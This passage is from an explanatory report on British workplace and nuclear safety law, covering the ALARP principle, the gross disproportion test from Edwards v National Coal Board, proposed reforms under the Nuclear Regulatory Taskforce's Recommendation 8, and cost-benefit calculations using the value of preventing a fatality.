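- some people bear the risk while others benefit, or the present generation leaves it to a later one

An event can cause great concern without killing many people. Four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993. In response, the government required commercial providers of certain adventure activities to hold licences, although few people had died in such activities and licensing was normally reserved for hazards like explosives and nuclear installations. Public consultation confirmed that people wanted the controls. The Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999 killed about 30 people, fewer than the number in HSE's criterion. HSE recalled in an old circular, reproduced by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2025), that the crash led to a public inquiry and damaged confidence in both the rail industry and its regulator.

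A duty-holder deciding whether its risks are ALARP must consider individual risk and societal risk, so it has to estimate how many people an accident could kill and how often. It does not generally have to estimate the public outcry. HSE itself considers the remaining concerns when it develops regulations and guidance, and the duty-holder carries out the measures these require. After Lyme Bay, for example, an activity centre had to obtain a licence but did not have to put a value on public trust.

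This division is sensible because a company has no authority to decide how much weight society should give to fairness or dread. HSE described the regulation of such hazards as "intensely political". But the boundary is less clear in individual cases. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, another withdrawn HSE guide, said that duty-holders might have to consider societal concern in certain well-defined circumstances, and that inspectors could take account of nearby schools and hospitals. HSE's current introduction for new staff, *ALARP "at a glance"*, says that public feeling may matter in operational work on high hazards as well as in policy.

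### Harm that reaches beyond one site

Using any of these figures requires an estimate of how often an accident will happen. HSE acknowledged that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even for chemical plants. ONR does not use the framework for deliberate attacks, because an intelligent adversary plans around the defences. Instead, it judges security qualitatively, considering the threat, the attractiveness and vulnerability of the target, and the possible consequences.

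The figures also apply to one site or activity at a time, and the criterion does not cap the total risk across them. If fifty sites each operated at HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about once a century. This may be tolerable for chemical works, because each site mainly threatens its own neighbours, and distance limits how many people one accident can kill.

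A pandemic that began in a laboratory could spread to every country, and some researchers fear harm on a similar scale from frontier AI. In such cases every operator would endanger the same people, so a separate limit for each would let the risk to everyone grow with the number of operators. HSE's criteria do not directly address harm of this kind. The ministers who considered Canvey Island were judging a danger to people living around a few industrial plants.

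## Gross disproportion as a legal test

An operator cannot determine from the framework's figures whether to pay for a particular precaution. Even if a chemical works is well inside the tolerable band, its owner still has to decide whether to add another alarm, valve or blast wall. For these decisions, British regulators apply a test from a 1949 case about a rockfall in a coal mine. Judges have since disagreed about the test's wording, and the government has promised to legislate on it.

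### Edwards v National Coal Board

A miner named Edwards was walking along an underground road when part of its side collapsed and killed him. The rock had a hidden flaw, and the mine's operators had not supported it at that point. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines after nationalisation. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so could avoid paying damages by showing that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

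The Board argued that it would cost too much to shore up every road in every mine. The Court of Appeal thought the Board should have considered the cost of securing only the roads that needed support. The Board had not shown that this cost was out of all proportion to the danger, so the widow won.

Lord Justice Asquith set out the calculation that a mine owner should make, and HSE still uses his words to tell its staff what the duty means. "Reasonably practicable", he said, is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the "quantum of risk" against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes liability only by showing a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Asquith added that the owner must make this comparison before any accident happens, so a firm cannot defend itself by pointing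 out afterwards that only one person died.

### Why the scales start tilted

Under the Edwards test, a duty-holder has to adopt a precaution that costs slightly more than the harm it prevents is worth, even though the precaution would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE tells its staff that the process is not really one of balancing, and gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

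A court could easily decide both examples under any version of the test. The word "gross" matters only when the cost exceeds the benefit by a moderate amount. Asquith did not say how large the gap must be, and HSE says that no simple formula exists. But HSE accepts that the gap can be wider when the initial risk is large. Regulators and firms later tried to express this idea as a multiple.

The test favours safety partly because of how Parliament drafted these duties. The 1911 Act required owners to make roads secure, and the 1974 Act requires employers to ensure safety. In both, reasonable practicability limits a demanding duty, and anyone relying on that limit must show that it applies. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts this burden on the accused even in a criminal trial.

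Another reason to require gross disproportion is that it leaves some room for error in estimating risk. A firm can get a quotation for a new ventilation system, but its estimate of how often the system would save a life may be wrong by a factor of ten. If firms could refuse every precaution whose estimated cost was slightly above its estimated benefit, they would often do so because of an optimistic guess about the danger.

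### Disproportion without "gross"

In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered another miner's death. Part of the roof of a gypsum mine had fallen on him because of a rare kind of fault that had not appeared in that mine for many years. The Lords found for the company because propping the roof throughout would have been expensive and would have given only partial protection against a very unlikely event.

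Lord Oaksey said that the answer depended on whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions were "disproportionate to the risk involved", without adding "grossly". Asquith's gross disproportion test was already five years old, although Fingleton quotes Oaksey's passage as the early position and treats gross disproportion as a later development. Lord Reid said in the same case as Oaksey that, because lives may be at stake, a court should not lightly find a practicable precaution unreasonable. An employer would therefore have had to justify refusing one under either wording.

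The direct challenge to the gross disproportion test came in 2011, in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*. Noise had damaged Stephanie Baker's hearing during her many years of work in a knitting factory. Official guidance at the time set 90 decibels as the level at which employers should act, and the noise was generally below that. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Supreme Court held by three to two that her employer was not liable. Lord Mance, in the majority, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which in his view required only that the employer show it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

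Fingleton reports that people disagree about whether this remark is binding. English courts must follow the reasoning that a higher court needed to reach its decision, but not its passing comments. Mance had already concluded that the factory was safe by the standards of its day, so he arguably did not need to decide how strict the practicability test was. The case was also a civil claim under an older Act, whereas breaching the general duties of the 1974 Act is a crime. But the two Acts use the same phrase, and a trial judge would hesitate to ignore what the highest court said about it.

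The view that the remark is not binding seems stronger, and officials have acted on it. HSE kept Asquith's definition when it updated its staff guidance in July 2024, and the UK government also described the case law in terms of gross disproportion in March 2026. But officials cannot settle what a statute means, and an employer facing prosecution could still ask the court to follow Mance.

### The European Commission's complaint

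Four years before *Baker*, Britain had defended the same statutory phrase against the opposite criticism, that it was too lenient. A 1989 European directive required employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect of their work. Member states could limit an employer's responsibility only for unusual and unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, or for exceptional events whose consequences it could not have avoided with all due care. Neither exception mentioned cost. The European Commission argued that by adding "so far as is reasonably practicable", section 2 of the 1974 Act let employers escape responsibility in many more circumstances, including when a precaution was available but expensive.

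The Court of Justice dismissed the complaint in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05) in June 2007. The Commission had read the workplace safety directive as making employers liable for harm to their workers regardless of fault, apart from the listed exceptions, but the court found no such rule in it. The Commission then had to show that the British phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" weakened the employer's duty itself, and the court held that it had not shown this.

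Britain defended the phrase as a strict one, telling the court that an employer could use the qualification only by showing a gross disproportion between the risk and the sacrifice. The Commission lost because it did not prove its case, so the judgment does not establish that a more lenient qualification would have been lawful. Britain has since left the European Union, so the directive no longer binds it. But its trade agreement with the EU commits it not to weaken workplace safety standards in a way that affects trade or investment.

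### Recommendation 8

In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce said that many stakeholders wanted a fresh look at how ALARP works in practice, particularly at what "reasonably practicable" means. Its final report went further. Recommendation 8 would abolish the gross disproportion test through regulations under the 1974 Act, which would ask instead whether a measure is proportionate. As Fingleton drafted it, the answer would depend on six factors:

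- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how badly it could harm people, and how many it could foreseeably affect
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from the Secretary of State or the regulator
- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, or restrict its extent or the way people carry it out

The first three factors describe the risk, and the fourth is close to Asquith's "money, time or trouble". A court applying Edwards already considers these four. The fifth is significant because ministers could influence what the criminal law requires by issuing guidance, without returning to Parliament.

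The sixth closely follows section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which allows a court hearing a negligence claim to consider whether demanding a precaution might stop a desirable activity. Parliament passed that section amid worries that fear of lawsuits was discouraging activities such as school trips. The taskforce would apply the same idea to nuclear power stations and to every other industry, because the general duties cover them all.

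There is a reasonable case for this factor. If a safety measure delays a reactor for a year and a gas plant runs in its place, the extra pollution also harms people, and an assessment limited to the reactor will omit that harm. But the wording is easy to satisfy, since almost any costly measure "might" restrict an activity in some way, and the list does not specify who decides what is desirable. The factor also gives operators a reason to claim that a precaution would make their project unviable, which outsiders will often struggle to check. HSE's original framework left Parliament to weigh the benefits of nuclear power, whereas under the sixth factor operators, inspectors and juries would weigh them again for each precaution.

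The six factors also have no weights or order. Fingleton wants decisions to "err on the side of proportionality", which in context means leaning away from excessive precaution. Asquith's test is vague about how large a disproportion must be, but a duty-holder can use it to decide a close case. The six factors would not be enough to decide one unless the regulations supplied a rule.

### The promised regulations

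The Chancellor accepted all the taskforce's recommendations in principle at the Budget in November 2025. The UK government published its detailed response the following March, but described its plans for the recommendation on gross disproportion in two different ways. In the main text, it promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for employers in the nuclear industry. In the annex, it promises to clarify the legal definition of proportionality, taking into account the changes the taskforce suggested. Defining the term would keep the existing test, which the taskforce's changes would replace. The main text also gives the existing test backwards, as whether the benefit is grossly disproportionate to the cost.

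Fingleton proposed regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act, which deals mainly with procedure and consultation. The government instead chose section 15, which contains the power to make health and safety regulations. Section 15 also allows ministers to modify the general duties for a specified class of case, so they could confine a new definition to nuclear sites.

Ministers promised to consult industry and trade unions in summer 2026 and to finalise any changes by the end of the year. It is unclear whether that consultation took place. ONR consulted that summer on its own assessment principles, not on the wording of the Act. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR and the Environment Agency wrote back to the Chancellor in September about safety case guidance, reactor design assessment and coordination between regulators.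 It mentions no change to gross disproportion. At the end of September, according to Wangmo, the Centre for British Progress found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations.

On the day the taskforce reported, Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, told clients of the law firm Burges Salmon that the original proposal had important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), asked how far the wider reforms would change nuclear safety law and how much they might reduce regulatory independence.

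Before the recommendation, the Nuclear Institute, the professional body for the nuclear sector, told the taskforce that the regulatory framework was mostly proportionate. It objected to how regulators sometimes applied the framework, and singled out the concept of reasonable practicability.

### Is Britain an outlier?

Fingleton's case for abolition rests partly on his view that the UK is "an outlier". He writes that gross disproportion "is not used internationally", and the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which advises governments on radiation, refers only to proportionate decisions.

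This claim is too broad. Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act and New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 both require duty-holders to consider, among other things, whether the cost of a measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Ireland's 2005 Act also uses the phrase in defining what is reasonably practicable. Britain may still be unusual among countries with nuclear power stations, since none of these three has any. But Recommendation 8 would amend an Act that covers all workplaces, and Britain is not alone in applying the test to workplaces generally.

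American experience also casts doubt on whether removing the phrase would prevent excess. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed dropping a fifty-year-old requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The requirement has never contained a gross disproportion test, but its critics make much the same complaint as critics of the British rule. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, called the principle a fair idea that in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures, and said that "reasonable" was ambiguous.

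### Does the test cause excess?

The taskforce's own examples suggest that most of the trouble comes from something other than the legal test. When Hitachi-GE sought British approval for its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, some inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool. They cited a rule that limited lifts to 30 centimetres at Sizewell B, a different kind of reactor. One alternative was a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. Fingleton says that the alternatives were grossly disproportionate and that some would have increased the risk. ONR accepted the original design after a long and expensive delay.

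The law already allowed the company to refuse the alternatives if they were grossly disproportionate. The Atomic Weapons Establishment similarly argued for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility, which saved about £94 million and nine months. In its staff guidance, HSE warns inspectors against demanding every conceivable barrier and accepts that bringing old plant up to modern standards may not be reasonably practicable.

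Fingleton also found that nuclear companies rarely quantify the costs and benefits of a safety measure, and that most of their ALARP assessments rely on qualitative argument. If a firm has not estimated whether a precaution costs two or twenty times its benefit, the law's demand for a wide gap between the two cannot be the reason it overspends. ONR has acknowledged cases where industry's or regulators' interpretation of the duty led to disproportionate outcomes. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* argues that ALARP is pushed to its limit because nuclear accidents are perceived as so severe.

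The wording may still contribute indirectly. A manager would have to prove gross disproportion with no agreed figure for it, and could be prosecuted if a court disagreed, so may find it easier to buy the equipment. Fingleton reports that companies expect arguing with a regulator to take more effort than complying. A clearer definition could reduce the fear of prosecution, so that fear is a reason to define the test but only a weak reason to abolish it.

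Outsiders cannot tell whether the reactor's ramp was typical, or how common the excess is, because the taskforce left out references for its case studies. The taskforce explained that it did this partly so that people would speak openly, which is understandable. But Stirling and Johnstone of the University of Sussex complain in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that it criticised current interpretations of nuclear risk without making its evidence easy to check.

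### Who pays and who bears the risk

The main argument for keeping the gross disproportion test is that whoever weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk has an interest in the result. A company that refuses a precaution keeps the money, while its workers and neighbours carry the risk. The neighbours may never have agreed to it, and the workers may have little choice. If costs and benefits were weighed equally, the company could impose a danger on them whenever it calculated that prevention cost a pound more than it was worth. The gross disproportion test requires it to spend somewhat more than that before it can stop.

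Critics can reply that the company does not always bear the cost. Electricity customers and taxpayers pay for much of what a nuclear operator spends, and money spent on a marginal precaution could prevent more deaths elsewhere. Fingleton adds that much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so companies have little financial reason to resist expensive demands. If so, the assumption behind the tilt fails in the nuclear sector, where firms may tend to spend too much on safety instead of too little.

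This is the best argument for reform, but it supports only a narrow reform. Most employers covered by the 1974 Act have competitors and cannot simply pass on their costs, so they have the usual temptation to economise on safety. Frontier AI developers racing one another would have it too if a similar duty applied to them. Recommendation 8, as drafted, would remove the gross disproportion test for builders and chemical companies on the basis of evidence about reactors. A nuclear-only definition under section 15 would keep the test for everyone else.

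Even the narrow version must be consistent with the government's promise that new regulations will not reduce the protection of workers and the public. If the word "gross" has legal force, replacing it with plain proportionality would let duty-holders refuse some precautions that the law now requires. If Lord Mance was right and it has none, the change would not reduce protection, but the duty would stay the same, so any savings would have to come from greater confidence among managers and inspectors.

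## Calculating whether a safety measure costs too much

Asquith told mine owners to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, but he did not say how to measure either. Engineers and economists have since turned his test into a calculation. They put a price on the harm that a precaution would prevent, multiply it by a factor representing "gross" disproportion, and compare the result with the precaution's cost. The courts have never adopted this method, so it can support a duty-holder's argument but does not replace the legal test.

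### The formula

A duty-holder may refuse a measure only if:

C > D × B

The safety benefit, B, is:

B = (R₀ − R₁) × V × T

The terms are:

- C: the net cost of the measure over its life, in pounds
- D: the disproportion factor, a number without a unit
- B: the harm the measure prevents over its life, in pounds
- R₀ and R₁: the expected deaths per year without the measure and with it
- V: the value of preventing a fatality, in pounds per death
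- T: the number of years for which the measure will work

Analysts price injuries and other losses in a similar way and add them to B.

HSE's withdrawn guide for inspectors of major hazard sites used the same relationship in a different form. Inspectors divided the cost of a measure by the number of deaths it would prevent, then divided the result by V. Suppose a sprinkler system costs £600,000 and would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths over its life. It costs £6 million per death prevented, which is three times the benefit if V is £2 million. The owner could refuse the system if the disproportion factor were 2, but would have to install it if the factor were 10.

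### What counts as a cost

A duty-holder may count the cost of buying and installing the measure and of training people to use it. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors reissued in October 2025, also allows it to count lost profit, for example when a power station has to shut down while engineers fit new equipment. But the duty-holder may count only the extra loss. If a station would have closed for 30 days of maintenance anyway and the new equipment extends this to 33 days, the cost of the measure includes three days' lost profit.

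HSE requires duty-holders to subtract any non-safety savings from the cost of a measure. If a new valve reduces leaks of an expensive chemical, for instance, the value of the chemical saved is subtracted from the cost of the valve. HSE's inspectors of major hazard sites also disregarded spending beyond what was needed for a fit-for-purpose solution, since a company could otherwise make any precaution look unreasonable by pricing the most luxurious version.

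ONR holds every duty-holder to the same standard, regardless of its size or whether it can afford the measure. Otherwise, people living near a struggling company would be entitled to less protection than people living near a rich one. However, ONR accepts that a company's difficulty in finding the means to carry out a measure can sometimes count as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved.

The calculation also excludes costs that fall on others. If two companies run neighbouring nuclear sites, one cannot refuse a precaution because of what the other would have to spend. ONR believes it has no legal authority to weigh national concerns such as "keeping the lights on". That may change, because in March 2026 the UK government promised to legislate so that ONR can consider energy, national security and economic growth.

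Some measures move a risk from one group to another. A factory that stores a dangerous liquid in drums instead of one large tank may protect its neighbours, but the workers who change the drums face more danger. HSE told inspectors to set that added risk against the benefit, as far as the duty-holder controls the risk.

### The value of preventing a fatality

The value of preventing a fatality (VPF) is based on what people would pay for a small reduction in their own risk. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay £20 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year, so the VPF would be £2 million. The VPF is not the price of a particular person's life, and because it is derived from small individual risks, it is no guide to the value of preventing human extinction.

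A common value is meant to make decisions about safety spending consistent. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends using evidence-based values more widely, which could increase spending on safety in some areas and reduce it in others where the benefits do not justify the cost.

The official value of preventing a fatality (VPF) has risen over time. HSE used about £1 million in its guide for major hazard inspectors, and by 2009 the figure was £1.59 million. The HS2 railway spent £100 million on a tunnel to shield about 300 rare bats, or some £330,000 per bat, which Fingleton describes as a sixth of the Treasury's value for a human life. His comparison suggests that the value is now about £2 million. Calculations that used older values therefore understate the benefit of a safety measure. UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, issued a new edition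 of *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) partly to update the VPF.

When HSE calculates the benefit of a safety measure, it includes the deaths the measure would prevent and the cost of the accident responses it would avoid, such as evacuations, food bans and restrictions on using land. For a nuclear accident, these responses could cost more than the monetary value assigned to the deaths.

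Analysts then have to compare money spent now with harm prevented later. They do this by discounting, which gives less weight to later years. HSE cites the Treasury's rate of 3.5 per cent a year for costs, but an effective rate of 1.5 per cent for safety benefits, because people value safety more as they become richer. At 1.5 per cent, £1 million of safety benefit in 25 years' time is worth about £690,000 today, compared with about £420,000 at 3.5 per cent.

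Discounting can make delay look attractive because it lowers the present value of costs that a company postpones for decades. ONR typically rejects this as a reason to delay dismantling an old nuclear plant. The plant continues to deteriorate, and the people who eventually have to deal with it may not have benefited from its electricity.

### Where the disproportion factors come from

The usual factors come from the public inquiry into Sizewell B, where John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 when the risk was low and about 10 when it was high. Nuclear inspectors took these numbers as their starting point, and HSE describes them as "rules of thumb".

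HSE has never turned these factors into an official scale. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate, so a court might reject an official number in a prosecution. The right factor also depends on the risk to each individual and the severity of a possible major accident, and two plants with the same individual risk may differ greatly in how many people an accident could kill. A fixed scale would be easier for companies to use, but it would imply that HSE knew which costs a court would find grossly disproportionate.

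HSE nevertheless gave inspectors of major hazard sites something close to a scale. It told them to use a factor of at least 10 at the boundary with the intolerable band, and at least 1, "and possibly at least 2", near the broadly acceptable band. In the nuclear industry, according to Fingleton, practice has been to use 10 at the Basic Safety Level and 1 at the Basic Safety Objective.

This leaves a lot of room for interpretation between the two ends. Suppose a member of the public has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a nuclear accident, which lies between the lower benchmark of 1 in a million and the upper benchmark of 1 in 10,000. If the factor rises linearly with the risk, from 1 to 10, it should be about 1.8. If it rises by the same amount each time the risk becomes ten times larger, it should be 5.5, which could require the company to spend about three times as much.

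The factor of 1 is also hard to reconcile with the law. It lets a company refuse a measure as soon as the cost exceeds the benefit, which is an ordinary cost-benefit test. HSE's lawyers had advised that courts would still look for gross disproportion when the risk was broadly acceptable. A factor of 1 may be a fair guide to how inspectors use their time, but a company that relied on it in court would risk losing.

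Economists have criticised the factors for the opposite reason. In a study commissioned by ONR, *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) argued that even a factor of 2 would be poor practice elsewhere in the public sector if the risks were very low and well understood, because spending the money on something else might save more lives. They thought multipliers could seem arbitrary, and preferred to adjust case by case for the harms that a calculation leaves out. But they accepted that a factor of 2 might be appropriate when the risks were uncertain, and that it was reasonable to demand more as a risk approached the intolerable band.

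Radov and colleagues also pointed out that nobody had a formal value for preventing a death when Asquith gave his judgment in 1949. The 2009 VPF was about 60 times the compensation that Edwards's widow received, after adjusting for inflation. They inferred that a cost Asquith would have called grossly disproportionate might be proportionate today. This comparison is a weak guide to what he meant, because compensation paid to a widow after a death measures something different from what people would pay to avoid the risk. But it does show that the strictness of the test depends on V as well as D. If the VPF doubles and the factor stays the same, companies can be required to spend up to twice as much on the same reduction in risk.

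### An explosion at a chemical plant

In its cost-benefit checklist for inspectors, HSE works through an example of how much a company should be prepared to spend on a measure that would eliminate the risk of an explosion at its plant. The explosion could kill 20 people and injure hundreds more. Its estimated frequency is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years.

The expected number of deaths over the plant's life is:

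20 × 1/100,000 × 25 = 0.005

HSE valued each death at about £1.34 million, so the benefit of preventing the deaths is about £6,700. Including injuries raises the total to about £9,300. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. HSE did not discount the benefits in this example, and discounting at 1.5 per cent would reduce them by about a sixth.

At today's VPF of about £2 million, the expected deaths alone are valued at £10,000, so the spending limit with a factor of 10 is £100,000. These sums are small for an accident that could kill 20 people because the chance of an explosion over 25 years is only 1 in 4,000.

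HSE chose a factor of 10 because the consequences would be severe, but a company could argue for less. On the societal risk lines that HSE used for screening, an accident with 20 or more deaths becomes broadly acceptable below about 1 in 200,000 a year. This explosion, taken alone, has only twice that likelihood, so a factor based on the risk band would be near the bottom of the range. With a factor of 2, the company could stop spending at £20,000.

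A tenfold error in the estimated frequency would matter even more. The table shows how it changes the spending limit, counting only deaths and using a VPF of £2 million:

| Frequency of the explosion | Benefit over 25 years | Limit with a factor of 2 | Limit with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million a year | £1,000 | £2,000 | £10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 a year | £10,000 | £20,000 | £100,000 |
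| 1 in 10,000 a year | £100,000 | £200,000 | £1 million |

Suppose a blast wall that would remove the risk costs £150,000. At the original estimate of 1 in 100,000, the company can refuse to build it even with a factor of 10, but if the true frequency is 1 in 10,000, the company has to build it even with a factor of 2. An error in the estimated frequency can affect the result in two ways, because a higher risk increases the benefit of the wall and also calls for a higher factor.

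For this reason, HSE expects duty-holders to carry out a sensitivity analysis, changing the assumptions to see whether the answer changes. This is especially important when a company uses the calculation to justify doing nothing. In its guide for major hazard sites, HSE told inspectors to apply the precautionary principle if serious harm is plausible and the evidence is too uncertain to rule out a measure with confidence. The company would then have to adopt measures that seem reasonable at first sight.

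Pessimistic assumptions can also overstate a safety measure's benefit. An engineer who doubles every uncertain figure to be safe may end up with a benefit many times too large, and multiplying that benefit by 10 then allows for the same uncertainty again. In its 2026 draft principles, ONR asks for best estimates when inspectors compare a plant's risks with the tolerability bands, because HSE based the bands on actual industrial data.

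### Automatic train protection

The best-known British dispute over such a calculation was about the railways. In 1988 a crash at Clapham Junction killed 35 people. The inquiry recommended that British Rail install automatic train protection, which monitors a train's speed and applies the brakes if the driver is about to pass a red signal. British Rail tried the system on two routes. By the mid-1990s, the industry estimated that fitting it across the network would cost more than £10 million for each death prevented.

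With a VPF of about £1 million, the cost was more than ten times the benefit. This exceeded the highest factor Locke had suggested, and ministers decided against installing automatic train protection nationally. The system would have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash of October 1999, in which a train without it passed a red signal and hit an express.

The crash alone could not show that the decision had been wrong, though many people took it as proof. The estimate already included some deaths from trains passing red signals. Critics would have needed evidence that such crashes were more likely or deadlier than the analysts had assumed, or that the system would have cost less. They could also argue that £1 million was too little to account for the damage such a disaster does to public trust.

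The railways also had a much cheaper option. Regulations made two months before Ladbroke Grove required a simpler system that automatically brakes trains at selected signals. It is less effective at high speed but can prevent many of the same accidents. Once it is in place, full protection has fewer deaths left to prevent, so its cost per death prevented rises. The order in which a company considers its options can therefore affect the result. HSE told inspectors to compare every option with the same starting point, and did not let a company choose a cheaper, less protective option if a better one was reasonably practicable.

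### Why nuclear companies rarely do the sum

Disputes in the nuclear industry seldom involve comparing numbers. When Radov and colleagues interviewed inspectors and companies, they found only one case where anyone had used a disproportion factor. The factor was 10, apparently because the hazard was large. Few interviewees understood how the factors were meant to work.

One reason is that nuclear inspectors mostly check plants against established codes and standards. Inspectors told the researchers that they did not normally need to know what a measure would cost, and that it was up to the company to object. But a company that believes it can object only when the cost is grossly disproportionate may not mention cost at all.

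According to Fingleton, companies routinely calculate how much a measure would reduce the risk, but usually not how much it would cost. He wanted them to use cost-benefit analysis more often, and regulators to be ready to make decisions based on it. He also wanted the calculations to account for the effects of long delays.

While British regulators were assessing the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, its designers added high-efficiency filters to two ventilation systems. Fingleton calls the change expensive and says it reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If he means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the reduction is 0.0001 mSv, which by the standard conversion lowers a person's yearly risk of death by 5 in a billion. At £2 million per death prevented, the benefit is worth roughly one penny per person per year.

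Even if a million people each received the full reduction for 60 years, the total benefit would be £600,000 before discounting. In practice, most people would live too far away to benefit that much. Fingleton does not give the price of the filters, so his example does not prove that their cost was grossly disproportionate. The filters may also have offered some protection in an accident, which his figure does not include. But the designers could have used a calculation like this to judge whether the filters were worth having.

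HSE does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to be the sole basis for an ALARP decision, or to undermine existing standards and good practice. It thinks a simple comparison of costs and benefits is enough for many decisions. ONR adds that a company cannot use the analysis to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering.

This restriction makes most sense for rare disasters. If nobody knows whether an explosion will happen once in 10,000 years or once in a million years, a calculation that looks precise may rest on a guess, and the company doing it benefits from guessing a low probability. Engineers can estimate the routine emissions relevant to the filters much more reliably, so Fingleton's call for more analysis is most persuasive for small, regular exposures. Companies need other grounds for deciding what is reasonable when they assess the rare disasters that people fear most.

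## Good practice, and how new hazards are judged without it

Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. The duty-holder adopts relevant good practice (the controls a regulator recognises as meeting the legal duty for a given hazard), then considers whether it could reasonably do more. The UK government's *Application of ALARP and BAT in nuclear industry* describes this as the usual approach even at nuclear sites. (BAT, or best available techniques, is a similar standard in environmental regulation.) For the rest of the argument, ONR asks two questions: what else could the company do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do it?

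A workshop owner deciding whether to put a guard on a saw, for example, does not need to estimate how many injuries it would prevent, because engineers and regulators settled that question long ago. HSE bases the good practice it establishes on its own risk assessments, so a firm that follows it benefits from an analysis it might not have been able to afford. HSE expects firms to follow good practice as a minimum, whatever their own estimates of the risk. The owner must also keep the guard on for even a five-minute job, however unlikely an accident is in that time.

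### What counts as good practice

ONR explains each word in "relevant good practice". A "practice" may be a piece of equipment, a training scheme, a maintenance schedule or a method of analysing risk. "Good" means good enough to reduce the risk ALARP. Best practice may go further than the law requires, and ONR tells inspectors not to consider it normally. "Relevant" means suited to the particular hazard and circumstances.

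ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court:

- Approved codes of practice come first because they have a special legal status. If a prosecutor proves that a firm ignored the relevant part of a code, the court can find the firm at fault unless it shows that it complied with the law in some other way.
- Guidance published by regulators comes next.
- Other written sources include guidance from government departments, standards bodies, trade associations and professional institutes.
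- Unwritten sources are the well-established habits of an industry.

Approved codes exist for relatively few hazards. In 1996 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, agreed to issue them only under certain conditions, including clear evidence of a significant or widespread problem and a strong case for a particular method of control. HSE still thought codes were especially useful where technology was developing rapidly, because a firm can use a different method if it is equally good.

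In practice, regulators decide what counts as good practice, though a company can propose its own and a court has the final say. A company may choose a different approach, but ONR may then ask for evidence that its approach reduces the risk as much. ONR discourages companies from combining parts of different standards when a single standard covers the whole subject, since the parts may not work together.

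### Old plant and new

Good practice changes as people learn more about a hazard or invent better controls. ONR expects the owner of an old nuclear facility to compare it with modern good practice, even if those standards are newer than the facility. But the owner does not always have to meet them, because an improvement can require a much larger sacrifice after construction, even if its safety benefit for each year of use is the same. For example, adding a second escape route to a drawing costs very little, but adding one to a finished building may mean closing it and cutting through concrete.

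A safety measure also has fewer years to produce benefits at an old plant. Before discounting, a measure worth £50,000 a year would be worth £3 million over the sixty-year life of a new plant, but only £250,000 at a plant that will close in five years.

Companies could abuse this argument by repeatedly announcing that a plant will close soon. ONR therefore accepts it only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years, and the remaining life is short compared with the plant's design life. The risk must also stay below the Basic Safety Levels. If a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable, ONR still expects the owner to look for partial improvements.

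### Choosing between design options

When no established practice fits, or a project is large or complex, ONR expects the company to compare a range of options, which engineers call "optioneering". This is most useful early because, as ONR points out in its guidance on regulatory decisions, companies can change a design most easily before they build it.

The design team defines the problem, identifies the legal requirements and the people affected, and lists the options, including partial measures and combinations. It then evaluates the options against factors it has chosen, such as safety, practicality and the time each would take. Finally, it records what it decided and why.

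ONR wants the team to start with the safest option and move to a less safe one only if the safer one is not reasonably practicable. Eliminating the hazard is generally preferred to reducing it, and reducing it to controlling it. Among controls, reliable equipment is preferred to procedures that people have to remember, and measures that protect everyone are preferred to those that protect one person.

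Suppose a factory uses flammable hydraulic fluid in presses that stand near a furnace. Its engineers might work through the options like this:

1. They consider a non-flammable fluid, which would eliminate the fire hazard. But it would damage the seals, and replacing the presses would cost £2 million to prevent harm valued at £20,000. The cost is a hundred times the benefit, so they record this and move on.
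2. They consider keeping less fluid near the furnace. A smaller tank is cheap, so they adopt it.
3. They ask what more they could do about the fire risk that remains. An automatic valve that shuts off a leaking pipe is also affordable, so they add it.
4. They write inspection procedures and train the operators, but do not rely on these alone.

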